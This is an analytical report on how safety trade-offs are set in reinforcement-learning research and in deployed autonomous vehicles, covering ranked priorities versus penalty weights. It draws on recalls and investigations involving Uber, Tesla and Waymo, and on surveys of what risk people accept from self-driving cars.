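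These settings matter for safety, although the statement "safety first, up to this limit" includes none of them. Spoor and colleagues used a software library called OmniSafe. According to its documentation, designers often have to choose the starting value of λ and its learning rate by hand. High values may lead to a low return and low values to violations, according to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, so designers "struggle to choose a compromise". They face the same compromise when they choose a weight directly.

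Settings unrelated to safety can matter just as much. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when the learning rate of a rival program's policy was raised from 0.000005 to 0.0003, the return on one navigation task fell to almost zero. In another failed run, the program's estimate of future cost fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. The program was minimising this estimate and had learned to lower it without making the robot safer. The researchers fixed this by preventing the estimate from falling below zero.

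An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a machine is should therefore ask for both its limit and its measured cost over several training runs.

### Ranked methods and their rivals

Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 tasks, again using recorded data. They trained it five times per task and evaluated it on 250 attempts. They report cost as a share of the permitted threshold, so a figure below 1 counts as safe. LexiSafe met the threshold on all 12 tasks. So did two of the other methods: LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and performance, and FISOR, which treats safety as a hard constraint.

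| Method | Return, five Safety Gymnasium tasks | Share of permitted cost | Return, seven Bullet Safety Gym tasks | Share of permitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe has the highest average returns, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it performs best within the safety limit. But it was less safe than LSPC-O on 11 of the 12 tasks. On HalfCheetah, both methods had a return of 0.97, but LexiSafe reached 69% of the safety limit while LSPC-O reached 10%. A strict safety-first ordering would therefore rank LSPC-O higher on that task.

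Yang and colleagues say that the exact cost is irrelevant once it falls below the threshold. This follows from their definition of safety and may be sensible for some hazards. It is harder to reconcile with their description of safety as a non-negotiable priority, which would probably lead a buyer to expect the safer of two equally fast machines.

Qiu and colleagues, whose method has a default tolerance of zero, got results closer to what the phrase suggests. Their simulated robot had to stay on a flat map, avoid a rectangular obstacle and reach a goal behind it, in that order of priority. They trained it with ten random starting points, for a million steps each. An avoidance score of 0 means the robot kept out of the obstacle.

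| Method | Avoidance score | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| LPPG-RL, Qiu and colleagues' method | 0 | 427 |
| The same method without its training scheduler | −12 | 704 |
| Ranked method by Tercan and Prabhu | −19 | 714 |
| Ranked method by Skalse and colleagues | −20 | 740 |

The safe robot visibly sacrificed performance for safety, with a goal score about 40% lower than either rival's, and Qiu and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this beside the safety result. But the zero tolerance cannot be what made the robot safe, because the version without the scheduler had the same tolerance and still entered the obstacle. The scheduler randomly picks how many of the top objectives to train on at each update, which stops the program from training mostly on the goal early on. In a version with two goals, the program without the scheduler avoided the obstacle, but it scored 199 on the more important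 goal and 604 on the less important one.

Qiu and colleagues blame one rival method's failures on thresholds that are hard to choose and the other's on sensitivity to multiplier settings. They may be right, but their main comparison doesn't test a range of values for either. Skalse and colleagues compared their ranked methods with constrained ones in 2022, and a later driving experiment had more success with the same policy-gradient method. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained it for 45 million steps in MetaDrive, and the car reached its goal without crashing in 98.7% of test runs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but longer training may well have mattered more than any tolerance setting.

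### Reusing a tuned value

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested whether a ranking could supply a weight for later use. Over three runs of the ranked program, the final weight on safety was about 5.7 times the weight on performance. They then discarded the ranking and trained new cars from scratch with this fixed weight, first on the same track and then on one with an extra lane and obstacle.

| Car | Crash-free test runs | Test runs that reached the goal | Average speed |
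|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked training, original track | 98.7% | 98.7% | 20.8 km/h |
| Fixed weight, original track | 100% | 0% | 7.5 km/h |
| Fixed weight, new track | 98% | 98% | 33.4 km/h |

The weight taken from the original track failed there but worked on the harder track. On the original track, the car moved slowly until time ran out, so it never had to pass the second obstacle. The speeds in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table, but both show the same cars arriving. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues regard the method as a success in building a safe environment because all the cars had few or no crashes, but a car that never moved would also meet that standard.

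The car probably crawled because training settled on a poor policy, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues suspect, and not because of the weight. At each step, the safety score rises by up to 0.5 for driving in the right-hand lane and by up to 0.125 for staying in the centre of a lane, and falls by up to 0.7 for driving below 20 km/h. From the averages in the paper, the crawling car scored about 0.09 per step for safety and the ranked car about 0.28, even after a deduction for its occasional crashes. The ranked car also drove faster and reached the goal, so it did better on both parts of the weighted total. On these figures, no positive weight makes crawling the better policy.

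The proposed remedy is a larger penalty for driving too slowly. This penalty is part of the safety score, so the top level of the ranking is a weighted sum, with weights for lane position, slow driving and crashes. On the new track, the car avoided crashes but never kept to the right-hand lane. Ranking safety above performance does not determine how much lane-keeping counts relative to the other parts of safety.

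The experiment used three runs per condition and a simulator with no randomness, so it can't establish whether tuned weights carry over. Other results suggest that they usually don't. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* applied one rule to several environments and arrived at weights of 0.3 in DarkRoom, 1 in a navigation task and 10 for the four-legged Ant. Spoor and colleagues found that the best weight depended on the task even after they had rescaled the weight.

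Limits also transfer poorly between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* set the largest cost budget at 50 in the navigation tasks and 15 elsewhere. In Spoor and colleagues' results, raising the limit from 10 to 25 transformed the robot's performance on Goal but did not improve it on Circle. A limit of 25 allows the same amount of cost on a new task, but it may not be a sensible limit there.

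### What researchers vary, and why the limit is often 25

Ten experimental papers from 2025 and 2026 give an impression of current practice, but they are too few to represent the whole field. Four report results for a range of weights: the paper by Spoor and colleagues, the paper by Yang and colleagues, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, and *OSIL* (2026), which learns safe behaviour from recordings. Two report results for a range of limits: the paper by Spoor and colleagues and the motorway study. *LOCU* varied the settings of the controller that adjusts the multiplier.

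Five papers used one limit or tolerance per task, or one fixed schedule, in their main comparisons. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* set a limit of 25 for its baselines, except one that requires zero cost by design. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set a limit of 0 for its baselines. The other three papers, by Yang et al., Qiu et al. and Mayoral-Macau et al., are on ranked methods. None of these papers varied its own method's tolerance and reported the effect on both safety and performance.

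Yang and colleagues varied the weight of the rival program by a factor of 500 and found it hard to tune, but they did not vary their own threshold, so their results cannot show that a threshold is easier to choose. This is a serious gap in the evidence for rankings. To fill it, someone would have to train the same machine with a range of slacks and a range of weights, spend the same effort on tuning each, and then test the chosen values on roads not used for tuning.

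Testing methods at a single limit can also exaggerate the differences between them, or produce a ranking that another limit would reverse. On Circle, Spoor and colleagues found that the fixed weight performed best at a limit of 10 and PID control at a limit of 25. They found no method that was consistently best, and they recommend testing each one at several limits.

The usual limits come more from habit than from any judgement about danger. The 2023 study that switched to zero took the limit of 25 from earlier work, and researchers were still using 25 in 2026. The 2020 study of PID control used 200 for one task. Spoor and colleagues note that people often set the limit to "an arbitrary value" without considering how restrictive it is. A shared limit is useful for comparing programs, and a simulated robot can break any limit harmlessly. But a company that borrowed 25 from a benchmark for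 a machine that works near people would have no evidence that the number was safe, or that anyone had thought it was.

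## Deployed vehicles: tolerances found in investigations, recalls and published rules

Official investigations have revealed a few of the limits and tolerances that companies set in their vehicles. No investigator showed that any of these vehicles ran a ranked learning program of the kind described so far. The cases still bear on the dispute because the settings affected how much safety a vehicle traded for a smoother or faster trip, and the official documents help show who knew about the settings.

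### One second in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct what the software did, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

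The vehicle was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the vehicle braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down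 gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms would otherwise make the vehicle perform extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist. The delay was therefore an allowance for error, and the NTSB accepted that such a pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. The rule that applied after the delay is harder to defend, because the software had by then checked the hazard and still predicted a collision, but would not brake hard merely to make it less severe. Under Tercan and Prabhu's definition of a threshold, a vehicle that cannot meet it still uses the safest option available, whereas Uber's software came close to treating all unavoidable collisions alike.

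The limit on jerk, which sounds like a matter of passenger comfort, made more difference here than the delay. The vehicle had about 22 metres left when it registered the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming brakes that respond instantly, suggests that without the delay but with the same jerk limit, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

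| Setting | At the time of the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | none |
| Limit on jerk | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Hard braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe | no | yes |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | off in automated mode | on |
| Highest test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. If so, the delay had no benefit at speeds up to 25 mph, although it may have prevented some false alarms at 45 mph. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time of the crash, and the NTSB listed the company's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

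The vehicle would have been safer in one respect with an additional ranking, for conflicting brake commands. The test vehicle was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two radar systems could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not assign priority if both systems sent it commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers from the two companies gave the brakes an order of priority for such conflicts.

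Outsiders learned about the settings slowly. In May 2018 the NTSB published Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quoted this alongside a press report, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had tuned the system to react less to unidentified objects. In November 2019 the NTSB's final report gave the length of the delay and both braking limits.

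In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, rather than any of these settings. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also concluded that the ban on hard braking in unavoidable crashes had made testing on public roads more dangerous. Uber's settings relied on an attentive person in the driver's seat, so judging how dangerous they were also required knowing how well the company supervised its operators.

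### A stop sign at 5.6 mph

From October 2020 until early 2022, Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, could take a car through an all-way stop without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions. The driver had to have the function enabled, the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to have "sufficient visibility" and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles.

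Tesla's filing does not explain what the function was for. Presumably it saved a few seconds at each junction and made the car drive more like a person. Tesla used in-car text, reproduced by InsideEVs, to tell customers that the "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles "may perform rolling stops". The text gave no speed and did not help people crossing the road. According to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, several Twitter users contacted NHTSA about the function. Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day.

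Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, denied there was any safety issue. The car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" and continued if the view was clear, he wrote in a post quoted by Insurance Journal (2022). His figure is well below the permitted 5.6 mph, but his argument has some merit. Tesla knew of no collisions, and a car braking at 7 m/s² from 5.6 mph stops in less than half a metre, not counting reaction time. The main risk was that the car would fail to detect someone. That depended on what the software counted as "relevant", "near" and "sufficient", and the filing gives no figures for these.

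The regulator could still act without estimating a collision rate. Most states require a full stop, as The Drive pointed out, so the regulator could compare Tesla's 5.6 mph with a legal limit of zero. Showing that one policy causes 1.1 collisions per million trips and another 1.0 would take data from hundreds of millions of trips. The agency needed two meetings, and Tesla removed the function with a software update.

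### From a number to a name

Tesla later made another safety setting harder to interpret. An earlier edition of its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, described how to set a "Max Speed Offset", the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. In October 2025 the company replaced this control with named profiles. According to a copy of the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the car now chooses its speed based on the profile, the speed limit and surrounding traffic, and more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed.

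In the newer edition of the manual, Tesla describes the five profiles without giving any speeds. With Sloth the car stays under the speed limit, with Standard it matches the flow of traffic, and with Mad Max it drives faster and changes lanes more often than with Hurry. An Electrek columnist (2026) complained that he could no longer tell the car how far above the limit he was comfortable driving. With the old control, drivers saw and accepted a specific figure, such as 10%, rather than a description like the one for Hurry.

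NHTSA contacted Tesla about its Mad Max driver assistance mode soon after the mode's release. The agency told reporters that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). That month it had also opened a wider investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening document lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and 23 injuries. These numbers do not show that any profile caused a crash. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA said it would also assess whether the system adequately warns drivers of what it is about to do.

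A taxi passenger is harder to hold responsible for how the car drives than a person at the wheel. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency estimated the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The claim is still an allegation, but investigators can test it by comparing recorded speeds with posted limits, whatever Tesla calls the speed setting.

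### When the order is wrong

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has recalled software that sometimes put clearing the way for a school bus ahead of staying stopped for it. Its vehicles have features that stop them from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses, but they must also remain stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release of August 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' behaviour. Some vehicles that were waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on.

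Waymo's remedy was software that "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles over appropriately remaining stationary". The filing mentions no numerical threshold. The features had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, until a change elsewhere in the program allowed the wrong priority order to affect how the car drove. Someone who had read both rules in advance might have approved each of them, and would have found the fault only by considering the case where the vehicle to let through is the bus the car has stopped for.

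Cameras on the buses recorded the violations. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause the same month, while analysing a rise in such incidents. The company updated its vehicles in November. Its Safety Board then reviewed evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and in December the company decided to recall the software in 3,067 of the vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

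Correcting the order did not end the violations. By late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23, some of them after the recall, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of them. On 12 January a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Even if the software now ranked staying stopped above moving on, that ranking could not help once the wrong answer had removed the reason to stop.

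In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Two other recalls each involved a conflict between two dangers. In May 2026 seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company blamed a failure to recognise construction zones, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Its new software gives construction zones more priority and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Putting safety first could not have settled this case, because the conflicting rules were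 both about safety. The word "may" also implies a confidence level at which the vehicle starts to slow, which the filing does not give.

The second recall concerned floods. On roads with higher speed limits, a Waymo vehicle that detected a lane possibly too flooded to cross might slow down without stopping. As an interim remedy, Waymo lowered the risk by not operating its vehicles where and when such roads were more likely to flood. Stopping on a fast road has its own risks, so the software needs some way to compare them with the risk of deep water. Neither the interim remedy nor NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows how it does so.

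A company's choice of comparison can leave out the setting that matters. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the vehicle had braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph and that, by its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating that choice of speed too, including the vehicle's intended behaviour in school zones.

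### Rules published in advance

In all these cases, outsiders learned of the setting or the order after the vehicles were on the road. Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks in 2019 so that people could debate the priorities before deployment. The rules form a partial order, so some pairs have no ranking. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. A manufacturer may add rankings but may not reverse those a regulator has fixed.

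Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van that will leave in a minute. The car can wait or pass at one of three distances. The figures are illustrative.

| Option | Gap to the van | Delay | Distance over the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | no passing | 60 seconds | 0 |
| Pass close | 0.6 m | 2 seconds | 0 |
| Pass at medium distance | 1.0 m | 3 seconds | 0.4 m |
| Pass wide | 1.5 m | 4 seconds | 0.9 m |

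The rulebook forbids collisions first, and none of the options is expected to cause one. Next comes leaving a minimum gap, then not waiting behind a stationary vehicle beyond a set time, then staying in lane, and finally saving time. The minimum gap and the longest wait are thresholds. With the ranking fixed, these two numbers decide what the car does:

| Minimum gap | Longest wait allowed: 20 seconds | Longest wait allowed: 60 seconds |
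|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | pass close | pass close |
| 1.0 m | pass at medium distance | wait |
| 1.5 m | pass wide | wait |

With a minimum gap of 0.5 m, the car passes close enough to hit an opening door without breaking any of its rules. A parliament that approved the ranking but not the numbers would not have decided whether the car should pass close, pass wide or wait. Leaving two rules unranked also leaves a decision to someone else. If the law did not rank waiting too long against crossing the line, then with a minimum gap of 1.0 m and a maximum wait of 20 seconds, the rules would not determine whether the car should wait or pass at medium distance. The manufacturer would have to decide, perhaps by weighting the two rules.

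However, anyone with a camera and a tape measure could check the numbers in this rulebook. An inspector who saw the car pass vans with a gap of 0.6 m would know that its minimum gap was 0.6 m or less, or that it was breaking its own rule. An inspector could not use this method to check the tolerance of 0.2 on action values in Li and Czarnecki's simulated city.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) later tested rulebooks as a way to control cars and judge their driving. Its program tries to satisfy every rule and, when that is impossible, relaxes rules according to their priority. The program can also judge a recorded drive, which fails if the program finds another path that violates the priorities less. To use such a test, an auditor would need the minimum gap and every other number in the rules.

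*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a handwritten rulebook with human judgement. People chose between pairs of ways to drive through 92 traffic scenarios. The researchers scored each drive on 14 rules, then compared the rulebook with statistical models trained on people's choices, including logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. The rulebook was easy to interpret and less accurate than the models, but not excessively so. The data also pointed to possible improvements in the rules. Both papers evaluated driving in a limited set of scenarios, so they provide no evidence that a published rulebook reduces injuries on the road.

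### What leaves a record

The critics are right that companies have put safety trade-offs in settings the public could not see. People in Tempe had no chance to question Uber's reasons for choosing a one-second delay. But the cases also support part of the argument for thresholds, because seconds, metres and miles per hour mean the same to an engineer, an investigator and a judge. Once they had the companies' numbers, the NTSB could say when Uber's vehicle would have braked, and NHTSA could compare Tesla's settings with the law.

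These cases are a biased sample. The Tempe settings became known because someone died, the rolling stop because it visibly broke a familiar law, and the school-bus violations because buses carry cameras to record them. A setting that raised a fleet's rate from 1.0 to 1.2 serious collisions per million trips, while every vehicle obeyed the traffic laws, would be much less likely to attract an investigation. The number of tolerances investigators have found is therefore poor evidence of how many exist.

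The sample may also be biased in favour of thresholds. None of these documents identifies a badly chosen penalty weight, but that may be because weights are harder to find. Suppose Tesla had given its software a penalty for delay at stop signs instead of a rule about 5.6 mph. The cars might still have rolled through, at speeds that varied with the traffic, the view and every other term in the total. NHTSA could have recorded the behaviour, but Tesla would have had no single rule to report or switch off. It would have had to change the weight and test the cars again, at junctions that might not have been typical. Waymo's school-bus recall, which corrected an order of priority and published no number, was closer to this case, because NHTSA was still trying to establish whether the remedy had worked a year after the company installed it.

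## Studies of people: which settings they understand and what risk they accept

Supporters of rankings say that people can state and inspect "safety first" more easily than a weight. This claim is partly about psychology, and researchers have tested some of it. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several good and bad features, have found that people often state weights badly. Psychologists have found that people resent an explicit price on a life. Survey researchers have asked how safe an automated vehicle must be before people accept it.

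### Weights that ignore the options

An analyst often scores each option on a scale from 0, for the worst one available, to 1, for the best. She then asks how important each objective is, as a share of 100%. The delivery vehicle's six policies range from 1.0 to 8.0 serious collisions per million trips and from 16 to 30 minutes. If someone gives safety 60% and travel time 40%, the implied penalty weight λ is

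(0.6 / 7) ÷ (0.4 / 14) = 3 minutes per unit of risk,

and the vehicle uses policy C.

Suppose the company withdraws policy E, the most dangerous. The remaining policies range from 1.0 to 4.0 collisions and from 17 to 30 minutes. The same weights of 60% and 40% now imply a λ of 6.5, and the vehicle uses B, even though nobody wanted E or changed their mind about safety. To keep λ at 3, the person would have to lower the weight on safety to 41%, and so say that travel time matters more than safety.

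The wider the range of outcomes on an objective, the more weight the objective should have. Decision analysts call this range sensitivity. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, changed the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results from several such studies, some of them on an index from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, the weights did not respond to the range.

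The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking, and Monat gives the index for each:

| Method | Question | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | How important is each objective? | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | How much does going from worst to best on this objective matter, compared with the others? | 0.62 |
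| Trade-offs | How much of one objective would you give up for a given gain on another? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the features of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, a choice that involves physical danger. According to Monat, the range of a feature's values had a negligible effect on the weights.

In Monat's example, a buyer gives price 70% of the weight when the three cars on offer cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a scale that runs from the worst price to the best, the cheapest car wins easily, although it is no better in any other respect. The same could happen with safety. If two policies differed by 0.1 collisions per million trips and someone gave safety 70% of the weight, the vehicle would choose the safer policy however many extra minutes it took, much as it would under strict priority. Monat accepts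 that people's failure to adjust their weights often leaves the final decision unchanged. Errors occur when the options are close together on an objective with a high weight.

Stewart and Ely, whom Monat quotes, suggested that the weights people state express "general values or attitudes toward the criteria" and not particular trade-offs. This supports using rankings, because someone who gives safety 60% may only mean that safety matters more than time, and a ranking records that without adding a false exchange rate. But a designer who wants a weight can avoid most of the problem by asking for it in minutes per collision, since a weight in those units should stay the same regardless of the options.

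All these experiments concern weights, so they don't show that people state tolerances any better. People might well give a slack of 10% with as little regard for the options as when they give a weight of 60%.

People's rankings can also depend on the question. In *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, the behavioural scientist Lara Suraci reports a December 2024 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK to pick their top two priorities for the transport system. Only 37% chose road safety, while 53% chose affordability and 46% chose equality across the country. Yet the same respondents were demanding about the safety of automated vehicles. Suraci suggests that people may take safety for granted until something new, such as an automated vehicle, makes them think about it. A designer who treated their first answers as a priority ordering would have ranked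 affordability above road safety, which is probably not what most respondents wanted for a vehicle.

### Prices that people resent

The trade-off method gives the most accurate weights, but the analyst has to ask a question that many people find offensive. For the delivery vehicle, the question would be how many hours of driving are worth one serious collision.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied why such questions offend. Some values, such as human life, are sacred, meaning that a community treats them as infinitely important and refuses to compare them with ordinary goods. Exchanging a sacred value for money is a taboo trade-off. In two experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm the threatened value.

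One of their scenarios concerns a hospital administrator called Robert, who can spend $1,000,000 on saving a boy named Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. Participants thought worse of him for taking a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two children instead, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him for it. So participants were judging not only the result but also whether he treated a child's life as something that money might outweigh.

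This outrage depends heavily on how the trade-off is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has redescribed it as routine or tragic. He also notes the economists' reply that scarce resources make such trade-offs unavoidable.

A penalty weight of 3 and a slack of 1.0 each select policy C for the delivery vehicle. The company could announce that it values a serious collision at 50,000 hours of driving, or that it puts safety first and accepts at most one more collision per million trips than under the safest policy. Tetlock's findings suggest that the first announcement would cause far more anger, although the same number of people would be hurt.

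Critics can take this as evidence that rankings work by hiding the trade-off. If people object to a choice under one description and accept it under another, the new wording has removed their objection but not the harm. A company has an obvious motive to prefer the wording that nobody protests, and it may have calculated the 50,000 hours before writing the announcement.

Supporters of rankings can answer that people are right to care how a company decides. On the third route compared earlier, a company that gave injuries a weight of 3 accepted twice the collision rate that a threshold of 2.0 allowed. Someone who objects to the weight may be objecting to the company's willingness to accept more risk, in which case the two announcements do describe different companies.

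This answer works well for a threshold that the company cannot easily change. It is weaker for a slack, because the limit moves with the safest option. It fails if the company recalculates the tolerance for each road from the value of the time saved, because the company is then pricing injuries and publishing the result as a tolerance.

People's resentment also affects what companies disclose. If publishing λ brings outrage and publishing a threshold does not, a company is more likely to publish the threshold. Anyone who also has the list of policies can then work out the implied λ from the threshold. A format that people resent less could therefore lead to more disclosure, provided the company publishes the number and not just the words "safety first".

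### How safe people say a vehicle must be

A regulator might try to avoid the argument about prices by asking the public directly what the threshold should be. Several researchers have tried something similar, with very different results.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, they asked how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before respondents would ride in it. People answered on a slider from 0% (the average driver's accident rate) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer. Half the sample answered the same question about a human driver for a ride-hailing company, and at the 75% and 90% levels more people would accept the human driver than an equally safe self-driving car.

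In the second study, the slider measured the share of American drivers who were less safe than the car. Shariff and colleagues changed it partly because many people may have read the first slider this way. The two scales can differ greatly. Suppose that over some period 20 of every 100 drivers have six accidents each and the other 80 have one each, an average of two. A car with 45% fewer accidents than average would have 1.1, so it would still be less safe than 80 of the 100 drivers.

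With the new wording, some respondents probably again confused a reduction in risk with a position among drivers. Before they answered, Shariff and colleagues gave them examples of cars that were "10% safer" and "50% safer", with the lifetime risk of death falling from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660 and 1 in 1,200, respectively. These examples described a reduction in risk, but respondents used the slider to choose a position among drivers.

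People who rated their own driving highly demanded more of the car. In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Participants' average rating of their own safety fell from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also lowered their standard for human drivers, but their standard for self-driving cars did not fall significantly. Over the whole study, participants required an average safety level at the 79th percentile for a self-driving car and the 68th for a human driver.

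*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) combines survey answers from 549 people in South Korea with those of 499 people in China, collected earlier for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). Each person read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and rated the risk on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". One group rated human driving and the other self-driving. Liu, Wang and Vincent counted the top two ratings as acceptance and fitted a curve to the answers. They read the risk that a given share of people would accept from this curve, rather than asking people for a threshold.

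| Share who accept the risk | South Korea, human drivers | South Korea, self-driving | China, human drivers | China, self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53 | 18 | 27 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.098 | 0.048 | 0.0075 |

The figures are deaths per million people per year. Liu and colleagues summarise the gap by saying that people want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. They then told 120 South Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. This group accepted its risk as readily as an earlier group had accepted the risk of a human taxi driver. But the researchers didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, so five times may be more than people require.

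Suraci's survey described safety levels in words instead of numbers and compared the vehicle with a "competent and careful" human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver. Of the 1,000 respondents, 3.7% would use an automated vehicle that was slightly less safe than such a driver, 36.8% one that was equally safe, 56.5% one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters one that was much safer. In the American survey, 11% accepted a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The countries and years differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the wording, because "slightly safer" sounds like enough, while a slider that ends at "all accidents eliminated" leads people to ask for more.

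### Whether the answers could fix a tolerance

Suppose human drivers have 4.0 serious collisions per million trips on the delivery vehicle's route. If the regulator requires the vehicle to be 10% safer than human drivers, the threshold is 3.6 and the vehicle uses policy F, which takes 19 minutes. If the vehicle must halve the human rate, the threshold is 2.0 and it uses C. If it must be four times as safe, it uses A and takes 30 minutes. If it must be five times as safe, none of the six policies qualifies. Each of these standards has some support in the surveys.

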